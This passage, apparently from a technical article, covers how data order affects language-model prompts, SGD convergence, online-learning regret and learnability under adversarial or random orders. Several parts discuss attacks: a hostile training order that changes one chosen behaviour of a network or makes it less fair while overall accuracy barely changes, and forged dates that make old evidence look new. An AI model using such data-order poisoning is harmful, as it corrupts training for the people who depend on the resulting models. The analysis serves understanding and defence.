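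A program could also have the model assess each item in a separate prompt and then add up the scores. The order of the items would then make no difference, though the order of the information within each item still could, as it did when Hämäläinen's models rated candidates one at a time.

### When the order carries meaning

Suppose an assistant reads two messages from the same colleague, "The meeting is at three" and "The meeting is at four". The later message is probably the correct one, but a model that treats the messages as an unordered set can't tell which came later. Averaging over both orders also discards this information, and would leave the model undecided between three and four.

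Some of the recency effect that Kawada and Kellis measured could therefore come from a tendency that is sensible in ordinary conversations, where later messages often correct earlier ones. A model that has learned this from its training data will give later messages more weight, even in a test where neither message is meaningfully more recent.

Blocking attention between documents can also make each of them harder for the model to understand. If one witness statement describes an argument and the next begins "I saw none of this", the model can't work out what "this" means until it reads the question. The same problem arises with the steps of a proof, a series of edits to a program or the chapters of a report.

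Even when the order of a prompt doesn't change the correct answer, a good order can make the problem easier. In the 2024 experiments on premises, models performed best when the premises followed the steps of the reasoning. Shuffling the premises for fairness would lose this benefit. For such problems, a fixed rule that puts the premises in a useful order may work better than a random order or an unordered set.

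Set-based methods are better suited to rival answers to one question, multiple-choice options and unrelated search results. If the order matters only for timing, the user can label each item with a date or a number and treat the items as a set, as with the dated letters in the earlier example. The label shows that the message about four o'clock came later, wherever it appears in the prompt. This protects the answer only if the dates are reliable, because someone who can alter them can make old evidence look new.

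## What can be proved about learning under the worst order?

A theorem can cover every possible order, including those that no experiment has tried. Its guarantee depends on what the adversary controls. In results about SGD on a fixed data set, the adversary arranges the examples within each epoch, but every example still appears once. In many results about *online learning*, where the learner makes a prediction before each answer arrives, the adversary also chooses the examples and the answers.

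### Losses with a single lowest point

Most proofs about SGD assume a *convex* loss, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Every local minimum of such a loss is also a global minimum, so training can't get stuck in a worse one. A *strongly convex* loss also curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so it has exactly one lowest point. Linear regression with a penalty on large weights has a strongly convex loss, as does the one-parameter model in earlier examples.

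With a strongly convex loss, order can't change where training is heading, only how close it gets. Suppose the one-parameter model trains for many epochs on 100 examples with target −1 and 100 with target +1, so the best value is 0. The table gives its typical distance from 0 at the end of an epoch:

| Learning rate | Random draws with replacement | Fresh shuffle every epoch | All −1 examples first, every epoch |
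|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.0013 | 0.050 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0071 | 0.00004 | 0.0050 |

Drawing with replacement picks each example independently, so 200 draws usually include more of one kind than the other. A shuffle always includes 100 of each, so only the order-dependent term causes error. The last column shows the worst order for this model. As the learning rate falls, its error shrinks faster than the error from uneven draws, and at 0.0001 even the worst order does better than random draws. But at that rate each epoch removes only about 2% of the error remaining from the starting point, so the model needs hundreds of epochs to get that close.

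### How fast each order converges

The general results follow the same pattern. They depend on the number of examples *n*, the number of epochs *K* and the *condition number* κ, which is the loss's greatest curvature divided by its least. A round bowl has a condition number of 1, and a long, narrow valley has a large one. Kim, Cha and Yun (2025), in *Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow*, compare the known rates for strongly convex losses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are:

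| Choice of examples | Loss above the minimum after K epochs | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws with replacement | 1 / (nK) | K may be smaller than κ |
| Fresh shuffle every epoch | κ / (nK²) | Each example's loss is convex, and K is at least about κ |
| Any order, including the worst | κ / K² | Each example's loss is convex, and K is at least about κ |

On the hardest problems, the worst order therefore leaves an error *n* times as large as shuffling does. Training in the worst order needs √n times as many epochs to reach the same error as shuffling, or about 224 times as many with 50,000 examples. It does as well as random draws only after about κ × n epochs. A hostile order can greatly delay this kind of training, but it can't prevent convergence if the trainer lowers the learning rate and keeps going.

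Engineers shuffled their data long before anyone could prove that it helped. In experiments, the error fell roughly as 1/K² with shuffling but only as 1/K with random draws. Gürbüzbalaban, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2019), in *Why Random Reshuffling Beats Stochastic Gradient Descent*, gave the first proof that shuffling has a faster rate. They assumed a strongly convex total loss whose curvature varies smoothly, and averaged the parameters from recent epochs. They proved a rate arbitrarily close to 1/K² for shuffling, and a rate of 1/K² for a corrected version of the method.

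A loss that is convex but not strongly convex can have a flat floor with many equally good solutions. For this case, older proofs covered shuffling only at learning rates below about 1/(nL), where *L* is the greatest curvature of any example's loss. With 50,000 examples, that is about 50,000 times lower than the limit for random draws. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed this restriction with a new bound on the expected error:

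D² / (ηnK) + min(1, ηnL) × ησ²

Here η is the learning rate, *D* is the distance from the starting point to a solution, and σ² measures how much the examples' gradients disagree at the solution. The bound for random draws lacks the factor min(1, ηnL), which is never above 1, but is otherwise the same. Apart from constants, shuffling's guarantee is therefore at least as good after any number of epochs, and better after enough epochs. Liu's *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026), an extended version, adds nearly matching lower bounds, which leave little room to improve the formula.

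Liu's guarantee holds on average over all shuffles, so it doesn't protect a trainer from someone who searches through random seeds for an unusually bad one. It also applies to an average of the parameters during training, not to the final parameters.

### A bad order with too few epochs

The guarantees for strongly convex losses hold only after at least about κ epochs, where κ is the condition number, but networks often have very large condition numbers and train for few epochs. Kim and colleagues studied how large the error can be in this situation when a fixed order is repeated in every epoch at a constant learning rate. Even if all the examples' losses have the same curvature, the error after K epochs can be as large as about 1/K. This is *n* times the bound for random draws, though that bound allows the learning rate to change during training.

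The result is worse if the examples' losses have different curvatures. The error can then be as large as about

κ × min(1, κ² / K⁴)

With a condition number of 10,000, this stays at its maximum for any number of epochs up to about 100. The proof uses a problem in which the examples' losses have their lowest points at the corners of a regular polygon. Each update moves the parameters a little further around the true solution, at a constant distance from it.

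If some examples have losses that aren't convex, the error can grow by a factor of about e^(κ/2K), where κ is the condition number and K is the number of epochs, up to a cap set by the starting distance. With κ = 1,000 and K = 50, that factor is about 22,000. When Kim and colleagues ran this problem, the error rose sharply under the fixed order but remained stable under other ways of ordering the examples. They conjecture that reshuffling is safe here but have not proved it.

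These results show how badly a learner can do under a fixed order when the data are designed to make that order fail. A manipulator can choose the order but not the data, and the worst order of an ordinary data set may do much less harm.

### How much better can the best order be?

The exponential gain that Rajput and colleagues prove for some one-parameter problems requires each example's loss to be convex, with smoothly varying curvature. They first show that some starting point and some sequence of orders lead exactly to the solution. They then show that two runs using the same orders approach each other exponentially fast, wherever they start. So with that sequence of orders, a run from any starting point approaches the solution exponentially fast.

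This can fail even with two parameters, *x* and *y*. Suppose one example has the loss x²/2 − x + y and the other has y²/2 − y + x. Their average is lowest when both parameters are 0. If training starts there with a learning rate of 0.1, one order ends the epoch at (0, 0.01) and the other at (0.01, 0). Both orders increase the sum of the parameters, so no sequence of orders can cancel the error.

Rajput and colleagues also give a one-parameter problem with two examples, one of them not convex, where no order improves on the 1/K² rate that random shuffling achieves over K epochs. But their comparison considers only the number of epochs, and careful ordering can still help when the number of examples, n, also counts. For example, GraB's guaranteed error falls as 1/(n²K²), compared with 1/(nK²) for shuffling.

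### Convergence to which solution?

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so theorems about them usually promise only that the gradient becomes small. Li, Lyu and Liu (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations*, prove a bound of this kind that covers arbitrary orders, fresh shuffles, one repeated order, and orders that depend on earlier epochs, as GraB's do. Apart from constants, the smallest squared gradient at the start of any epoch is at most

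LF / K + (LF × imbalance / (nK))^(2/3)

where *F* is how far the initial loss is above its lowest possible value. The imbalance, Mohtashami and colleagues' measure of how uneven an order is, can be proportional to *n* in the worst order, but is typically proportional to √n in a random one. For 50,000 examples, this makes the second term about 37 times larger for the worst order.

The theorem requires a learning rate of at most about 1/(32nL), which for 50,000 examples is less than a millionth of 1/L. It also assumes a limit on how far any example's gradient can be from the average. For a single repeated order, Li and colleagues obtain a better bound if the parameters stay close to their starting values, as they might in fine-tuning. The bound improves because an order that is balanced at the start then stays fairly balanced.

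A network can reach a small gradient at different solutions, depending on the order of its examples. Suppose the average loss is (*x*² − 1)²/4, which is zero at *x* = −1 and *x* = +1 and has a peak between them at *x* = 0. The loss on example A is this average plus *x*, and the loss on example B is this average minus *x*. Training starts at the peak, with a learning rate of 0.1. If A comes first in every epoch, *x* settles at about −0.94, and if B comes first, it settles at about +0.94. The two solutions fit the training data equally well, but they could give opposite answers to a new question.

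The result depends on the starting point. From 0.5, both orders lead to a value near +1, because neither can move the parameter back over the hump. In a real network, order can determine which of several distant solutions training reaches, but only if training passes close enough to a dividing line of this kind. A convex loss has no humps, so convergence theorems for convex losses can't be used to work out how often this happens.

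### Regret

In online learning, the usual measure of success is *regret*:

regret = learner's total loss − total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight

Suppose a learner chooses between options X and Y in every round, then sees how much each lost. It follows a rule called Follow-the-Leader, which picks the option with the smaller total loss so far. In an opening round, X loses half a point and Y loses nothing. Over the next 1,000 rounds, X loses a point in 500 rounds and Y loses a point in the other 500. If these losses alternate, starting with Y, the learner picks the losing option every time. It loses about 1,000 points, while always choosing Y would have lost 500, so its regret (the difference between the two) is about 500. If all of Y's losing rounds come before X's, its regret is about 1. In a random order, its regret is about 19 on average.

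*From Average Sensitivity to Small-Loss Regret Bounds under Random-Order Model* (Sakaue and Yoshida, 2026) describes the same weakness in general terms. Follow-the-Leader does very well when losses come independently from one distribution, but fails when an adversary chooses the sequence. Alternation, which protected readers of search results, is the most harmful order for Follow-the-Leader.

A safer learner gives each option a weight that shrinks exponentially with its total loss so far, then picks an option at random according to the weights. With *N* options, *T* rounds, and losses between 0 and 1, it can keep its expected regret below √(T × ln N / 2), which is less than 19 in the example. The proof works for any sequence of losses, so the bound holds for every order of the rounds. The best fixed choice is also the same in every order, because reordering the rounds doesn't change any option's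 total loss.

This learner's weights also depend only on totals, so, like a Bayesian's beliefs, they end up the same in any order. But a learner can have low regret without this property. Online gradient descent, which takes an SGD step after every round, has regret guarantees for convex losses, yet the one-parameter model ended at +0.40 or −0.40 after the same 200 examples, depending on which kind came first. A regret bound limits the learner's losses along the way, but someone who controls the order can still change its final beliefs.

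### When only the order is random

In the *random-order model*, an adversary chooses all the examples or losses in advance, but a random shuffle decides their sequence. *Optimal Rates for Random Order Online Optimization* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2021) studies this model for losses that are strongly convex on average, although individual ones may not be convex. Earlier work had shown that an adversary who also controls the order can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In random order, the paper's methods keep regret proportional to the logarithm of that number.

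A shuffled sequence still isn't quite the same as independent draws. Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2025) show this in *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* with a contrived learner. It picks the first option until that option suffers the same loss twice or a loss outside a certain list of *T* values, and only then starts to learn. With 10,000 independent draws from 10,000 equally likely losses, the first repeat comes after about 125 rounds on average. If each of the 10,000 losses appears exactly once in random order, no loss repeats, so the learner never starts to learn.

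Bernasconi and colleagues fix such failures by having the learner train on independent draws from the examples it has already seen. In several standard problems, regret under random order then grows at about the same rate as under independent draws. If the person running the learner controls the order, they can shuffle a data set chosen by an adversary to get this benefit.

### One threshold and 1,000 points

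A simple classification task shows how much depends on the adversary's powers. Each point is a number between 0 and 1. Points at or above an unknown threshold are labeled "high" and the rest "low". The learner must predict each label before seeing it.

An adversary who chooses each point and label can force a mistake in every round. The adversary starts with the point 0.5. If the learner predicts "high", the adversary answers "low", so the threshold must be above 0.5, and the next point is 0.75. If the learner predicts "low", the adversary answers "high" and continues with 0.25. Each answer halves the range of possible thresholds but never empties it. After 1,000 rounds the learner has made 1,000 mistakes, although some threshold would have classified every point correctly.

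Now suppose the adversary fixes 1,000 different points and a threshold in advance, and the points arrive in random order. The learner can be wrong only about a point between the highest "low" point and the lowest "high" point it has seen. So if it is wrong at step *t*, the new point must be either the highest "low" or the lowest "high" point of the first *t*. Each of those *t* points is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of a mistake is at most 2/*t*. Summing over 1,000 steps gives at most about 15 expected mistakes. A learner who always answers "low" when unsure can be wrong only about "high" points, which halves the bound to about 7.5.

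Order-only manipulation lies between these two cases because the points and labels are fixed, but the adversary chooses their order. Suppose 500 points are "high" and the learner answers "low" when unsure. If the "high" points come first, from highest to lowest, the learner gets all 500 wrong.

The learner can limit its mistakes if it sees the points in advance, without their labels. A threshold can divide 1,000 points in only 1,001 ways. For each point, the learner predicts the label that most of the still-possible divisions give. Every mistake rules out at least half of the remaining divisions, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, whatever the order.

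| Adversary's power | Mistakes on 1,000 points |
|---|---|
| Chooses every point and label during the game | 1,000 |
| Chooses only the order, learner answers "low" when unsure | Up to 500, if 500 points are "high" |
| Chooses only the order, learner sees the unlabelled points first | At most 9 |
| Chooses the points and threshold, but the order is random | At most about 15 expected |

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

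Two measures of a set of classification rules explain these differences. The first, the *VC dimension*, is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a single point can be labeled "high" or "low", but no threshold can label the lower of two points "high" and the higher one "low".

The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of rounds in which an adversary can force a mistake every time while at least one rule still fits all the answers. It is infinite for thresholds on a continuous line, because the adversary can keep halving the range, but it is nine for thresholds on 1,000 known points.

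Bernasconi and colleagues prove that the VC dimension determines whether a set of rules is learnable in random order, just as it does for independent draws. A set is learnable if the average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. When an adversary controls both the examples and their order, the Littlestone dimension determines learnability instead. Thresholds on a line are therefore learnable in random order but not against this adversary.

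The proof uses a learner that always chooses the rule with the lowest loss on the examples so far. With a VC dimension of *d*, its expected regret over *T* rounds in random order is at most

8 × √(d × T × ln(T / d))

For thresholds, this gives a bound of about 665 over 1,000 rounds, which is much weaker than the bound of 15 because it also covers labels that no threshold fits. Over a million rounds, it gives about 29,700, or about 0.03 per round. The theorem concerns errors made during learning. The learner refits its rule to all past examples at every step, so the order doesn't affect which rule it chooses after seeing all the examples, except perhaps when two rules are tied.

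### Targeted changes in deep networks

None of these theorems limits how far someone can change one chosen behaviour of a deep network by reordering its training data. Convergence theorems concern the loss or gradient averaged over the whole data set. If a group makes up 1% of the examples, a network could go from classifying the whole group correctly to misclassifying all of it, and overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point. The hostile order that Ganesh and colleagues used to make networks less fair also left overall performance almost unchanged.

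Strongly convex models are better protected. If the learning rate is low enough and training lasts long enough, their parameters approach the same point whatever the order of the examples, so each prediction approaches the same value too. Divisible updating and order-free architectures avoid the problem in other ways, but SGD on an ordinary network has neither. The VC theorem doesn't apply to such training either, because SGD doesn't refit the network to all past examples at every step.

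A theorem that ruled out targeted manipulation would have to bound how much any order could change a chosen output, for a given network, data set and learning-rate schedule. The formula for the order-dependent term approximates this change over a few small steps. But in Sweeney's tests on language models, the formula became much less accurate after 20 steps on each kind of data, and a full training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.
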